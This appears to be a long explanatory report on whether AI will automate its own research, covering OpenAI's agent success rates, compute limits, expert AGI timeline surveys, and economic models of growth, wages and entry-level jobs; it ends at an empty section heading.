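OpenAI reports that in October its agents completed, without human help, 46% of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. On tasks of four to eight hours, the rate rose from 13% to 35%. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents' Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) shows large differences between types of task. Agents succeeded at 79% of the tasks that involved monitoring training runs, but at only 25% of those that involved writing the code that serves finished models to users.

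These shares cover only the tasks researchers chose to give agents, not all research, and researchers probably avoid handing over jobs that seem hopeless. OpenAI said in September that an AI classifier judged whether each task had succeeded and that it left out cases where the outcome was unclear. It also reported that people had stepped in at least once in more than half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks over the previous six months.

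Use of the agents has grown even faster than their success rates. Before June, they worked less than the people in OpenAI's research organization did. By mid-August, they were working 3.1 eight-hour days for every day a person there worked. The median researcher used more than $600 of AI a day in August and $2,400 by the November report. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) puts the heaviest use at $23,000 a day.

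High-level planning still made up a minimal share of what the agents wrote, though this share may understate their role in planning, since a short plan can matter a great deal. The work left to people limits how much agents can speed up a whole project. If agents did half the work instantly and people did the rest at their usual speed, the project would still take half as long as before. OpenAI expects the tasks that are hardest to automate to take up more of its researchers' time and become the main bottlenecks.

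### Experiments need compute

A million AI researchers would still need chips to test their ideas. In *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), Parker Whitfill and Cheryl Wu estimated how far extra researchers can make up for a lack of compute, using data from OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. In their first model, researchers and compute were good substitutes, so a laboratory with more AI researchers could keep advancing on the same chips. Their second model accounted for experiments near the frontier needing more compute as AI models get bigger. There they found almost no substitution, in which case extra researchers would add almost nothing without extra chips.

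They had data from only four companies, so they could not tell which model was right. Kwa's formula is a compromise between the two. It lets labor keep raising output but makes the loop harder to sustain. If compute stayed fixed while AI labor grew in proportion to A, research effort would grow only as A^0.55. For progress to accelerate, an r measured against labor and compute together would then have to exceed 1/0.55, or about 1.8, which is above most of the central estimates.

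OpenAI's experience in August suggests that chips are scarce. After the company restricted experiments on its Astra model for security reasons, the computing power allocated to those experiments fell by 59% in a week. Experiments on other models took up about 85% of the freed capacity, so researchers evidently had plenty more waiting to run.

People who expect an acceleration reply that better researchers need fewer experiments, because they choose more promising ones, run them on smaller models and stop failures early. They add that compute is growing. Kwa estimates that it triples each year, which alone would increase research output by a factor of 1.6 a year. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) notes that METR found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year. Anthropic redacted the analysis behind that finding, so outsiders don't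 know how close the limit is. If the loop depends on ever more chips, it also depends on continued funding for them.

### Telling good results from bad ones

An automated research loop will build on failures if its tests score them as improvements. Some AI research can be checked reliably. A laboratory can measure whether a change lowers the loss or speeds up a calculation, and AlphaEvolve relied on this kind of test. But a change that helps a small model may not help a large one, and a lower loss doesn't show whether a model has better judgment.

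In *ResearchGym*, Garikaparthi, Patwardhan and Cohan (2026) show how few research problems can be scored automatically. They began with 1,387 recent conference papers, narrowed them to 90 and ended up with five. They removed each paper's new method and asked an agent to invent something that beat the older methods. An agent running on GPT-5 succeeded in only 1 of 15 attempts, but that time it also beat the original paper's method. In *AIRS-Bench*, Lupidi, Gauri and colleagues (2026) found that agents beat the best human result on 4 of 20 research tasks.

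The scores on both benchmarks come from models that are now well out of date, so they are mainly of historical interest, but scoring research is still difficult. Garikaparthi and colleagues found that writing a reliable grader was the main obstacle to adding more problems. They also cite evidence that AI judges reward superficial novelty and are poor at predicting which ideas will work. If AI can't judge research, people will have to do it, and a laboratory with thousands of AI agents could produce far more results than its staff can read.

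But AI judges can be useful without being perfect. Human reviewers make many mistakes too, and science advances because later experiments expose some of them. An AI judge that filtered out most bad ideas would still save researchers time, as long as it didn't also reject the unusual good ones.

### Whether AI can invent a new paradigm

Mathematics is the best place to test whether AI models can invent new methods or only improve existing ones, as some sceptics believe, because a new idea there leaves a clear record. On 6 October 2026 OpenAI released an AI proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, a central problem about the limits of efficient approximation that had been open since 2002. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson reported in *The Mathocalypse* that Dana Moshkovitz, who had worked on the conjecture for years, said the proof introduced a completely new construction.

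This makes it hard to argue that models only recombine what they have read. The new construction does build on known techniques, but so do most human inventions, including the transformer behind today's language models.

Mathematics is also unusually favorable to AI. People had stated the conjecture precisely years before, so the model didn't have to find a worthwhile question. A proof checker can reject a bad attempt in minutes at almost no cost, and confirming a correct proof takes no laboratory work. The search for a new AI paradigm has none of these advantages. When Google researchers introduced the transformer in 2017, they tested it mainly on translation, and its wider importance became clear only as others trained much larger versions over several years.

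Time may be a bottleneck. If the missing breakthrough is a way for models to build up skills over six months of work, a full test takes six months, however many agents are available. The agents could test many methods at once, or look for a one-day test that predicts the result of the long one, but they would still need some long tests to check its predictions.

So far, AI's contributions to its own development have been less striking than its proofs. Bot Mutiny reports METR's finding that AI could not yet, entirely on its own, make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of model training. Anthropic's researchers described "signs of life" that suggested this could change soon.

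### Signs of the loop speeding up or fading

METR's figure of two is compatible with any value of r, because effort and pace both rise when AI first becomes useful for research, even if r is far below 1. The important question is whether the pace keeps rising after that. Cotra warns that simply extrapolating compounding acceleration leads to superintelligence within a year, but also says that AI has to help researchers more and more just to hold progress at its new rate, because the remaining improvements are harder to find.

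The most useful measurement would be the compute needed to train a model to a fixed level of ability on unpublished tests. At the usual rate of algorithmic progress, this halves about every seven and a half months. The loop would be speeding up if the next halvings took four months, then three, then two, while staff and research compute grew no faster than before. It would be fading if they took four months, then five, then six, even though the models doing the research kept getting better.

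Sarma and colleagues suggest that forecasters who expect slow progress should revise their assumptions if AI automates more than half of AI research. That share is easier to observe, but it could pass 50% without much effect on the pace of progress if people still had to do the slowest parts. Public benchmark scores are even easier to observe, but they appear months after the models exist internally and don't show whether gains came from better algorithms or bigger training runs.

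An experiment could show how much of any speed-up AI had caused. An AI company could randomly assign year-old AI models to some of its teams, give every team the same compute, and compare how much they improved the company's algorithms over three months. METR had trouble running a similar trial because programmers no longer wanted to work without AI. They might be more willing to work with older models than with none, but a company racing its competitors would have to accept slower work from some of its researchers.

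## What expert surveys and forecasts say

Nobody has yet run most of the decisive experiments described above. People who want an answer sooner often poll AI experts on what is still missing and when human-level AI will arrive. Such polls go back at least to 1972, so we can compare some of the older answers with what happened.

### Which methods experts expected to matter

Müller and Bostrom (2016), in *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence*, reported a survey they ran in 2012 and 2013. They invited about 550 people, including conference audiences, members of the Greek AI association and the 100 most-cited AI researchers. The 170 who replied could pick any number of 17 options that might contribute most to a machine able to do most human professions as well as a typical person.

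| Approach | Share choosing it |
|---|---|
| Cognitive science | 48% |
| Integrated cognitive architectures | 42% |
| Algorithms learned from studying the brain | 42% |
| Neural networks | 40% |
| Faster hardware | 37% |
| Large datasets | 36% |
| Systems with a body | 35% |
| A method nobody knows yet | 33% |
| Systems based on logic | 21% |

Today's frontier models combine neural networks, fast hardware and large datasets, which came fourth, fifth and sixth in the survey. Integrated cognitive architectures, which join hand-designed modules for memory, perception and reasoning, have produced nothing comparable. Respondents already had a strong clue that neural networks trained on large datasets were promising, because one trained on more than a million labeled photographs had won a major image-recognition contest by a wide margin in autumn 2012, shortly before the first invitations went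 out.

Still, the miss was small. Cognitive science beat neural networks by only about 14 votes, and nobody can fully grade the list until human-level AI exists. If human-level AI turns out to need a kind of memory that researchers copy from people, cognitive science will look like a better choice.

By 2025, many researchers doubted that the methods that had worked so far would lead to AGI. The Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), a leading scientific society, surveyed 475 people for a report on the future of AI research. According to The Decoder's *Most AI researchers are skeptical about language models achieving AGI*, 76% thought that scaling up current approaches was unlikely or very unlikely to produce AGI. More than 60% thought a system with human-like reasoning would have to be at least half symbolic. About two-thirds of respondents were academics, and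 53% were from North America.

The 76% may not describe the whole sample. AAAI (2025) let respondents choose which topics to answer questions about, and only 31% chose embodied AI. If the AGI questions were also optional, the figure covers only people interested enough to answer them. The wording is also ambiguous. A language model that learns a game by taking better notes could count as scaled-up current methods or as something new, and it is unclear how symbolic a neural network is when it writes its own programs.

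AAAI does not seem to have repeated the question in 2026. The survey is good evidence that academic researchers doubted scaling in early 2025, but many may have changed their minds since AI began proving famous conjectures.

### When experts expect human-level AI

The largest surveys about when human-level AI will arrive are now mostly of historical interest. In *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, Grace and colleagues compare researchers' answers from 2022 and 2023, before and after most people had heard of ChatGPT. The date by which researchers gave a 50% chance of high-level machine intelligence moved from 2060 to 2047, and the date for full automation of labor moved from 2164 to 2116.

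The order of the questions probably accounts for part of the 69-year gap between these two nearly identical events. Before giving a date for full automation, respondents estimated when machines could replace truck drivers, surgeons, retail salespeople and AI researchers, then thought of a job likely to be among the last to be automated. Anyone who had just predicted that this job was a century from automation could hardly choose an earlier date for all jobs. Respondents answered the question about high-level machine intelligence without these steps, and only that question included the assumption that science would continue without major disruption.

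The method of combining answers may widen the gap further. Grace and colleagues average everyone's probabilities for each year and report the year in which the average reaches 50%. If 40% of respondents think full automation is centuries away, the other 60% must give it an average probability of 83% before the combined forecast reaches 50%.

Smaller changes in wording also change the forecasts. When the researchers asked for the year by which high-level machine intelligence would have a 50% chance of arriving, the answer was 17 years away. When they named the years and asked for the probabilities, the 50% point was 34 years away. Because wording has such a large effect, the 13-year shift between the two surveys, which used the same wording, is more informative than either date.

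The main current panel is the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), which the Forecasting Research Institute has run since mid-2025. It includes AI scientists, economists and people from industry, as well as superforecasters, who have strong records of predicting world events. Its demanding definition of AGI requires a commercial system to outperform a professional at the 90th percentile on at least 90% of the non-physical tasks in every desk occupation, at no more than five times the cost.

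The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports that experts surveyed in April and May gave a median date of 2050 for AGI, with a 25% chance by 2039 and a 75% chance by 2065. These dates assume that most panelists will agree before 2100 that AGI exists, which the median expert considered only 80% likely. Allowing for the 20% chance that they won't moves the median date to roughly 2057.

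Forecasting platforms give earlier dates. Grace and colleagues report that the median forecast on Metaculus, a website where anyone can post forecasts, was 2039 in 2023 and 2031 in 2025. Both figures predate the 2026 results, so the current median could be quite different. Croxton (2026) reports in *‘I was seriously wrong’* that some experts now think superintelligent AI could arrive as soon as 2027.

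The heads of the laboratories also expect AGI soon. In October 2026 Hassabis expected it within two to three years. In November Legg put the chance of minimal AGI before 2028 at over 50%, with a provisional estimate of 65%, according to Digg's *Shane Legg gives 'Minimal AGI' before 2028 a 65% shot*.

| Forecaster | Asked | Event | Central date |
|---|---|---|---|
| Müller and Bostrom, 170 people | 2012–13 | Most professions, at a typical person's level | 2040 |
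| Grace and colleagues, 461 researchers | 2022 | High-level machine intelligence | 2060 |
| Grace and colleagues, 1,714 researchers | 2023 | High-level machine intelligence | 2047 |
| Grace and colleagues, 202 researchers | 2022 | Full automation of labor | 2164 |
| Grace and colleagues, 774 researchers | 2023 | Full automation of labor | 2116 |
| Metaculus users | 2025 | AGI | 2031 |
| LEAP experts | April–May 2026 | AGI as LEAP defines it, if before 2100 | 2050 |
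| LEAP superforecasters | April–May 2026 | AGI as LEAP defines it, if before 2100 | 2047 |
| Hassabis | October 2026 | The full range of human cognitive abilities | 2028–2029 |
| Legg | November 2026 | Minimal AGI | Before 2028 |

Legg and the LEAP experts could both be right, because a system that can do what most people can do might still be decades from beating the best tenth of professionals in every field. A difference in standards doesn't explain why Hassabis's date is about 20 years earlier than LEAP's, because his standard is at least as high. Some of that gap may exist because the LEAP survey closed months before the autumn's proofs. The rest is a disagreement about how fast AI will improve.

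### Setbacks are missing from the questions

None of these surveys included a direct question about how likely a plateau, a crash or another AI winter is. Müller and Bostrom, like Grace and colleagues, asked respondents to assume that scientific activity would continue without major negative disruption, so someone who expected investors to pull out in 2028 might reasonably have ignored that expectation when choosing a date.

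LEAP's first wave came closest to asking about a setback. It described scenarios of slow, moderate and rapid progress by 2030, but even the slow scenario included some progress. LEAP also asked panelists what share of the panel would later choose each scenario as the best match, rather than how likely each scenario was. The average answer for rapid progress was 23%. A panelist who was certain that progress would be moderate could still give that answer if they expected 23% of the panel to judge it rapid.

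Other questions concern particular causes of a setback. LEAP has asked what might block AGI by 2040, and the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* covers when a major government will restrict the release of a model. Sandle (2026), in *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk*, reports that more than half of the researchers in a survey favored slowing or stopping frontier development, which is a preference rather than a forecast.

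Grace and colleagues asked researchers how AI progress would have differed if the past decade had brought half as much funding, research effort or progress in algorithms, or a much smaller fall in the cost of computing. Respondents thought the smaller fall in computing costs would have slowed AI the most, which suggests they would take a chip shortage seriously. However, unusually many answered that progress would have been unaffected or would have stopped altogether, so some probably misunderstood the question.

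### Who answers and what they stand to gain

Müller and Bostrom's sample shows how much the choice of respondents can affect a survey's results. The response rate was 65% among people at AGI conferences that Müller and Bostrom had hosted or organized, and 10% in the Greek association. The AGI group's median date was 2040, compared with 2050 for the most-cited researchers. Because the AGI group supplied 72 of the 170 replies, it pulled the overall median toward 2040.

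Grace and colleagues did more to avoid a biased sample. They paid participants $50, revealed little about the questions in advance and compared people who answered with people who didn't. Only 15% of those they contacted in 2023 took part. Researchers with more than 1,000 citations were less likely to respond, but citation counts had no significant effect on the dates participants predicted. Participants with undergraduate degrees from Asia, however, expected high-level machine intelligence 11 years sooner than everyone else.

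A drawback of avoiding enthusiasts is that only 7.6% of the respondents had thought "a great deal" about when such AI would arrive. Most were experts on some part of AI but were unfamiliar with this question. People who choose to discuss AGI don't agree either. *How Far Are We From AGI* (2024) describes a poll at a 2024 workshop on the subject, in which 37% of the researchers thought AGI was more than 20 years away.

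Legg and Hassabis have thought about the question for decades and can see unreleased models. They also work for a company that competes for customers, staff and investment, and forecasting early dates helps it attract all three. Academics have interests too, because few universities can afford to train a frontier model, which gives their researchers reason to hope that progress depends on new ideas. These interests don't prove anyone wrong, but they make the forecasters' past record more important.

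### Forecasts that were too fast and too slow

Early forecasts of human-level AI were too optimistic. In 1965 Herbert Simon, one of the founders of AI, predicted that machines would be able to do any work a person can do within twenty years. Stuart Armstrong and Kaj Sotala collected 95 dated predictions of human-level AI in *How We're Predicting AI—or Failing To* (2012). More than a third put it 15 to 25 years after the prediction was made, which is close enough to matter but too far away for anyone to check soon. Experts' predictions were similar to non-experts'.

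Several surveys roughly fit this pattern. The central date was 27 years away in Müller and Bostrom's survey, and 24 years away for both Grace's 2023 respondents and LEAP's experts. Other results don't fit. At a 2006 conference marking 50 years of AI, 41% of those voting thought machines would need more than 50 years to simulate every aspect of human intelligence, and another 41% thought they never would. On Metaculus, the forecast for AGI went from 16 years away to 6 in two years, so those forecasters were clearly reacting to events.

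Forecasts of particular abilities have been both too early and too late. When Grace and colleagues repeated 18 questions from 2016 about specific tasks, 15 of the predicted dates had moved later, which suggests that the earlier answers were too optimistic. In mathematics, the 2023 respondents expected much slower progress than has occurred. They predicted that AI would write a bestselling novel about 20 years before it solved a famous open problem. That order now looks badly wrong, although the Riemann proof may not strictly count because the survey question required a solution without further human input.

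LEAP's experts made a similar mistake more recently. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025) reports that in the first survey wave they gave a 60% chance that AI would solve a Millennium Prize Problem, or substantially help to solve one, by 2040. That is equivalent to a constant chance of about 6% a year for 15 years. AI helped to settle two of these problems within about a year and a half.

Other misses in the same direction suggest that this surprise was not just bad luck. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* reports that both experts and superforecasters had underestimated progress on three earlier benchmarks. In spring 2026, LEAP asked how long a software task AI would be able to complete with 80% reliability by the end of the year. The median forecast was 3.4 hours among experts and 3.5 hours among superforecasters.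 METR measured 3 hours and 6 minutes on 8 May, before the survey had closed.

Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, scored 18 months of forecasts and found that superforecasters and the public had underestimated progress the most. AI experts also underestimated it, but by less. Company leaders slightly overestimated it, and things they expected in six months typically took six to 18 months. The result favors Todd's 2025 argument that AGI by 2030 was a serious possibility, though Todd's own forecasts were also too low.

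The leaders' forecasts fare worse in AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026). By September, the site had settled five well-known predictions and marked four as wrong, including Elon Musk's that AI would be smarter than any human by the end of 2025. The site deliberately picks the loudest claims, so its results are a poor guide to typical forecasts. They do show that someone can be right about the direction of progress and still be unreliable on their boldest dates.

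People who expected fast progress did well in a forecasting exercise for 2025. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* describes the participants as mostly junior AI professionals, half of whom expected high-level machine intelligence by 2030. Their median forecasts for benchmarks on AI research were mostly accurate. AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026* adds that the participants underestimated how fast AI companies' revenue would grow and overestimated how much the public would care about AI.

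This recent record is a good reason to give LEAP's 2050 forecast less weight than its panel of experts would otherwise deserve. It is weaker support for dates like 2028, because most of the successful forecasts concerned benchmarks about a year ahead, and someone can predict test scores well but still misjudge how much of a job the tests leave out. As Sarma and colleagues point out, the field has few resolved forecasts to learn from, and none concern human-level AI itself.

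Some forecasts will never add to that record because nobody can score them. The *State of AI Report*, by the investor Nathan Benaich, publishes predictions each autumn and grades them a year later. Lee (2026), in *AGI 2027 예측은 채점될까*, notes that two of last year's ten predictions came true, five partly did and three did not. The last prediction in the October 2026 edition is "AGI 2027", and it does not define AGI.

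## Expected effects on growth, jobs and wages

People who agree on when human-level AI will arrive can still disagree about its economic effects. US income per person has grown by about 2% a year for 150 years, and neither electricity nor the computer changed that long-run rate, according to Conversable Economist's *Growth effects of AI modest for a decade or two at least* (2026), which summarizes the work of the economist Charles Jones. Some researchers think AI could push growth above 30% a year. Others expect it to add less than a tenth of a percentage point a year over the next decade, or expect large changes that take several decades to arrive.

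### The case for explosive growth

Erdil and Besiroglu (2023), in *Explosive growth from AI automation*, call growth explosive if world output in one year is more than 30% above its highest earlier level. At 30% a year, the economy would double every two years and eight months, compared with every 23 years at 3%.

They argue that the number of workers limits growth today. A country can use some of its output to build more machines, but it can't build more workers. Each extra machine therefore adds less than the one before, because there are no extra people to run it. If AI could do everything workers do, a country could build both. Doubling the machines and the AI workers would then double output, and the extra output could be used to double them again. If some of the AI workers also did research, technology would improve at the same time, so output would more than double in each round and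 growth would speed up.

Growth could be explosive even if technology stood still. In a simple version of their model, it exceeds 30% a year if

c ≤ s^(10/7) × $150,000

where c is the cost of building an AI that does one person's work, and s is the share of output that the economy saves and invests. Erdil and Besiroglu put c at about $15,000, based on the price of computing in 2023 and an estimate of how much calculation a human brain does. A savings rate of 20% would then be enough, which is normal for a rich country. But the result depends heavily on the cost. At $150,000 per AI worker, the economy would have to save everything it produced. The lower figure also assumes that AI software is as efficient as the brain, and the model needs AI to replace physical labor as well as desk work.

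Epoch AI's *GATE* (2025) simulates a feedback loop in which investment buys effective compute, which automates more tasks, which raises output and pays for more investment. The model includes the cost of expanding quickly, and users can add a resource in fixed supply, such as land. It leaves out shortages of training data and doesn't distinguish manual from cognitive tasks. In the standard version, a benevolent planner who can foresee the results decides how much to invest. Real investors, who lack that foresight, would probably invest less.

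Erdil and Besiroglu consider it about as likely as not that widespread automation will lead to explosive growth by 2100. Their main doubts are about regulation and about resources, such as energy, that take a long time to expand.

### The case for modest gains

Daron Acemoglu, an economist at MIT who shared the 2024 Nobel prize, starts from individual tasks. Acemoglu (2025), in *The simple macroeconomics of AI*, multiplies the share of tasks that AI will affect by the average saving on each. AI could help with about 20% of tasks, but using it would be profitable within ten years for only 23% of those, and it would cut their total cost by about 14%. That gives

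0.20 × 0.23 × 0.144 = 0.0066

or a gain in productivity of about 0.66% over the whole decade.

These inputs come from studies of much weaker models, and the 23% comes from research on computer vision. Even doubling all three would raise the gain to only about 5.3%, or half a percentage point a year. Acemoglu's method can't produce explosive growth with any inputs close to these. It is also accurate only for fairly small changes, and it leaves out the possibility that AI speeds up science. So it works well for estimating the effect of AI as an office tool, but it can't rule out a much larger effect from AI that replaces most workers.

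### AI as normal technology

*AI as Normal Technology* predicts that the transformative effects of AI will unfold "over decades" because diffusion, the spread of a technology into use across firms and households, is slow. The usual precedent is the electric motor. Factory owners first used one large motor to turn the same shafts and belts that a steam engine had turned, and gained little. The large gains came decades later, when each machine had its own motor and owners could rearrange the factory around the work.

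*Why AI hasn't replaced software engineers, and won't* (Narayanan and Kapoor, 2026) applies this view to software engineering, the profession where AI is most advanced. It divides an engineer's work into deciding what to build, building it, and delivering it, which includes testing the result and taking responsibility for it. AI has mostly sped up the building. Before coding agents, developers spent between 9% and 61% of their time writing code, depending on the study. Making coding instant would raise output by 10% to 156%.

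Narayanan and Kapoor don't expect better models to take over the rest, because companies and lawmakers can choose to keep people accountable. Their forecast depends partly on those choices, and a company that checks less might undercut its careful competitors, at least until something goes wrong. Agents also already do some of the testing. The argument is stronger for medicine and law, where rules about responsibility already exist.

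Surveys show that individuals have taken up AI much faster than firms. According to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026*, generative AI reached about 53% of the population within three years, faster than the personal computer or the internet. *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* analyzes a US Census Bureau survey in which only 18% of firms used AI between November 2025 and January 2026, although those firms employed 32% of workers. More than half of the firms that used AI did so in three or fewer parts of the business, such as sales. A person can start using a chatbot in an afternoon, but a firm may have to change its procedures, contracts and staff.

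### Why the last task matters

The forecasts differ so much largely because of what happens to the work that AI can't do. Imagine an economy with ten equally important tasks, in which

output = 10 / (1/x₁ + 1/x₂ + … + 1/x₁₀)

and each x is the amount of one task that gets done. At first every x is 1, so output is 1. AI then takes over nine of the tasks and does more and more of each, while people keep doing the same amount of the tenth.

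| Amount of each automated task | Output with nine tasks automated | Share of income earned by the tenth task | Output with all ten automated |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 10% | 1 |
| 10 | 5.3 | 53% | 10 |
| 100 | 9.2 | 92% | 100 |
| 1,000 | 9.9 | 99% | 1,000 |

If AI automates nine of ten tasks, output cannot exceed ten times its starting level, however good the AI becomes, but automating the tenth task removes this limit.

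Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I*, call tasks like the tenth "weak links". The size of the effect depends on the elasticity of substitution, σ, which measures how easily more of one task can make up for less of another. If AI does an unlimited amount of the tasks that now account for a share s of spending, output is multiplied by

(1 / (1 − s))^(σ / (1 − σ))

as long as σ is below 1. The example above uses a σ of 0.5. Jones and Tonetti prefer 0.3, at which unlimited amounts of nine tasks out of ten would raise output only 2.7-fold. At 0.75 they would raise it a thousandfold. A forecast of AI's economic effects therefore depends on σ about as much as on the AI.

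Software accounts for about 2% of US GDP, so at a σ of 0.5, unlimited software would raise GDP by only 2%. Jones and Tonetti estimate that cognitive labor accounts for about a third of GDP. With their preferred σ, unlimited cognitive labor would raise GDP by 19%. That is a surprisingly small gain from something close to human-level AI, which by definition covers only cognitive work.

The 19% figure assumes that displaced workers add nothing to the remaining tasks. In the ten-task example, if everyone displaced from the other nine tasks could do the tenth equally well, output could rise by a further factor of up to ten. Accountants can't become electricians overnight, but over twenty years many young people could train for different work. The calculation also leaves out research, and AI scientists might design the robots that automate physical work.

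Jones and Tonetti simulate future growth with a model that includes research. If automation continues as it has in the past, growth is still only 2.5% a year in 2075, and incomes in 2060 are 13% higher than they would be if growth stayed constant. If machines throughout the economy improve as fast as computers have, growth is close to 10% a year by 2040. It then increases without limit before 2060, unless some essential tasks always need people. In *Weak links and limits to economic growth* (2026), Bayesian Investor replies that automation will come sooner than Jones allows for, and expects growth of at least 30% by 2040.

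The historical data behind the simulation are weak. Jones and Tonetti asked ChatGPT which tasks had been automated and when, an approach they call a "heroic measurement". They estimate that machines have improved at least 3.6 percentage points a year faster than people at the same tasks. When they assumed automation had been half as fast as ChatGPT's answers indicated, this minimum fell to 0.1 points.

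Companies also have a strong reason to automate weak links. In the table, the tenth task earns 92% of all income once the AI does 100 units of each of the others, so anyone who could automate it would make a fortune. Genewein and colleagues expect similar pressure to automate work that still needs people. Some of that work may resist automation for a long time. Jones and Tonetti's examples include rewiring a renovated building and helping a patient with dementia through a confused night. *Redistributive Policies for the Times of Transformative AI* (2026) predicts that if people no longer limit growth, physical capital such as factories and power plants will.

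### Wages and labor's share of income

Partial automation can be good for workers as a group, because work that only people can do becomes scarce and well paid. Jones and Tonetti estimate that machines' share of tasks in US private business rose from 33% in 1950 to 81% in 2023, while capital owners' share of income rose only from 35% to 42%.

Some workers would still be worse off. In the model in *The Economic Benefits and Costs of AI* (2026), people whose work AI can do move to other tasks, and their wages fall in absolute terms. Wages rise faster than GDP for people whose skills complement AI, including those who build it.

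In *Scenarios for the Transition to AGI* (2024), Anton Korinek and Donghyun Suh describe a race between automation and the growth of capital. In their model, wages can keep rising if people can always move on to harder tasks that machines can't yet do, but wages collapse if AI can do every task. They can also fall before that point if automation displaces workers faster than new machines and buildings create demand for labor.

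*We Won't be Missed* (Restrepo, 2025) is less bleak about wages, because in its model total wages don't fall below their pre-AGI level even once AI can do all work. Workers could in principle set up a zone without AI and produce what they do today, so in an efficient economy they must earn at least as much as they could there. But nobody will pay a worker more than it would cost to have AI do the same job. If the computing needed to replace an accountant costs $20,000 a year, an accountant can earn at most $20,000.

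This guarantee covers only the total, so individual wages can still fall a long way. It also holds only if computing power and human skill are the only scarce resources. People in the zone would need land and energy, and the AI economy might outbid them. Restrepo acknowledges this problem but expects AI to help expand the supply of both.

Even if total wages don't fall, labor's share of income approaches zero. For example, if wages stay at $15 trillion while the economy grows from $30 trillion to $300 trillion, labor's share falls from 50% to 5%. Nearly all the new income goes to the owners of the computers, so most people's living standards would depend on taxes and on who those owners are.

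Restrepo also argues that some of the tasks left to humans don't hold back growth. An economy can't keep growing without more energy or logistics, but it could grow with a fixed amount of live theater. If the work people keep is mostly optional in this way, growth can accelerate while many of them still have familiar jobs.

How suddenly wages change depends on whether computing power or algorithms limit AI progress. If computing power is the limit, AI takes over each task gradually as chips get cheaper, and workers have time to move to other work. If algorithms are the limit, a breakthrough can suddenly make a skill replaceable, and pay for it drops at once.

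### Productivity and the investment boom

Controlled studies find that AI makes people more productive, but national statistics showed few gains as of February 2026, according to Imas in *Who Uses AI (and How)?*. Rinehart (2026) warned in testimony to the US Senate that gains on single tasks don't automatically produce measurable gains in productivity or wages, partly because adoption is uneven. According to Brookings' *Research on AI and the labor market*, earlier technological revolutions took years or decades to show up in economic data because firms first had to change how they worked. Explosive growth has clearly not begun, but the lack of visible gains could reflect small effects or slow diffusion.

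Spending on AI can raise GDP even if AI makes nobody more productive. For example, building a data center adds to GDP. Global corporate investment in AI more than doubled in 2025, according to Stanford HAI. The growth that comes directly from this spending would disappear if companies stopped investing.

The boom also makes labor's share of income harder to interpret. Economists would expect that share to fall if AI were replacing workers, but it had been falling for decades before ChatGPT, and large profits from selling chips would lower it further even if AI replaced nobody.

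Official statistics may miss some of the benefits. *A New Theory of Value for Post-AGI Economics* (2026) summarizes the "productivity J-curve" described by Erik Brynjolfsson, Daniel Rock and Chad Syverson. When a firm adopts a major new technology, its staff spend time redesigning procedures and learning new skills. The statistics count those hours as work but mostly don't count the results as investment, so measured productivity looks worse at first and improves later. GDP also leaves out most of the value that people get from free or cheap services. Stanford HAI puts this value at $172 billion a year for US users of generative AI, or about half a percent of GDP, which is too little to turn ordinary growth into a boom.

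### More code than finished software

Programming is the best place to look for large effects, since AI is good at it and programmers adopted it early. Narayanan and Kapoor describe a study called *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, which covered 100,000 developers on GitHub, a site where programmers store and share code. AI agents increased lines of code eightfold but software releases by only 30%.

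Developers also throw away much of the code that agents write. Narayanan and Kapoor cite SWE-chat, a set of records from open-source developers who volunteered to log their work with coding agents. Only 44% of the agents' code survived into the versions that the developers saved. These volunteers may not be typical of developers in general.

The gap between the growth in code and the growth in releases is roughly what the weak-link model predicts. The automated part of the job, writing code, expanded enormously, but finished output grew much less because people still had to decide what to build and check that it worked. A 30% rise in releases would still be a large gain if the new software were as useful as the old, but a count of releases doesn't measure usefulness.

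### Entry-level jobs

The most detailed evidence on jobs comes from the payroll company ADP. *No Widespread Displacement, but the AI Employment Gap for Young Workers* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026) uses its data to compare occupations by how much of their work AI can do. Between November 2022, when ChatGPT appeared, and June 2026, employment of 22-to-25-year-olds fell by about 11% in the most exposed occupations and grew by about 10% in the others. Young workers' employment in the most exposed occupations therefore fell by about 19% relative to the others, compared with 15% a year earlier.

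Experienced workers show no such gap, and there is no sign of economy-wide job losses. Firms are mostly hiring fewer young people rather than dismissing those they have. Employment has fallen most in occupations where people use AI to do tasks for them, and has held steady or grown where they use it to help with tasks. Brynjolfsson and colleagues also found that young workers lost ground in jobs based on textbook knowledge, while experienced workers gained in jobs that depend on practice.

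Interest rates alone don't explain the pattern, because the gap kept widening long after rates had peaked. But Brynjolfsson and colleagues don't claim to have shown that AI caused it. The gap shrinks when they account for education, some of the trends began before many people used generative AI, and the differences are smaller in national surveys than in ADP's data. SIEPR, Stanford's institute for economic policy research, sees a generally weakening job market, with fairly stable employment in the occupations most exposed to AI. Both findings can be true, because people aged 22 to 25 are so small a part of the workforce that a large change in their employment barely affects the total.

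Layoff announcements are less reliable. In a survey of more than 1,000 executives cited by Narayanan and Kapoor, 21% had made large cuts in anticipation of AI's effects, while only 2% had done so because of AI they were already using. New York State asks companies whether AI contributed to a mass layoff. By late May 2026, only Nespresso had said it did, in a notice covering 46 of about 25,000 workers.

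AI can reduce employment even when layoffs are low, because a firm can shrink by not replacing people who leave. Narayanan and Kapoor report a Federal Reserve estimate that employment of software engineers is still growing, but about three percentage points a year more slowly than it would have without AI. Experienced workers are doing well now, but firms may later run short of them if fewer young people get a first job.

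### What economists forecast

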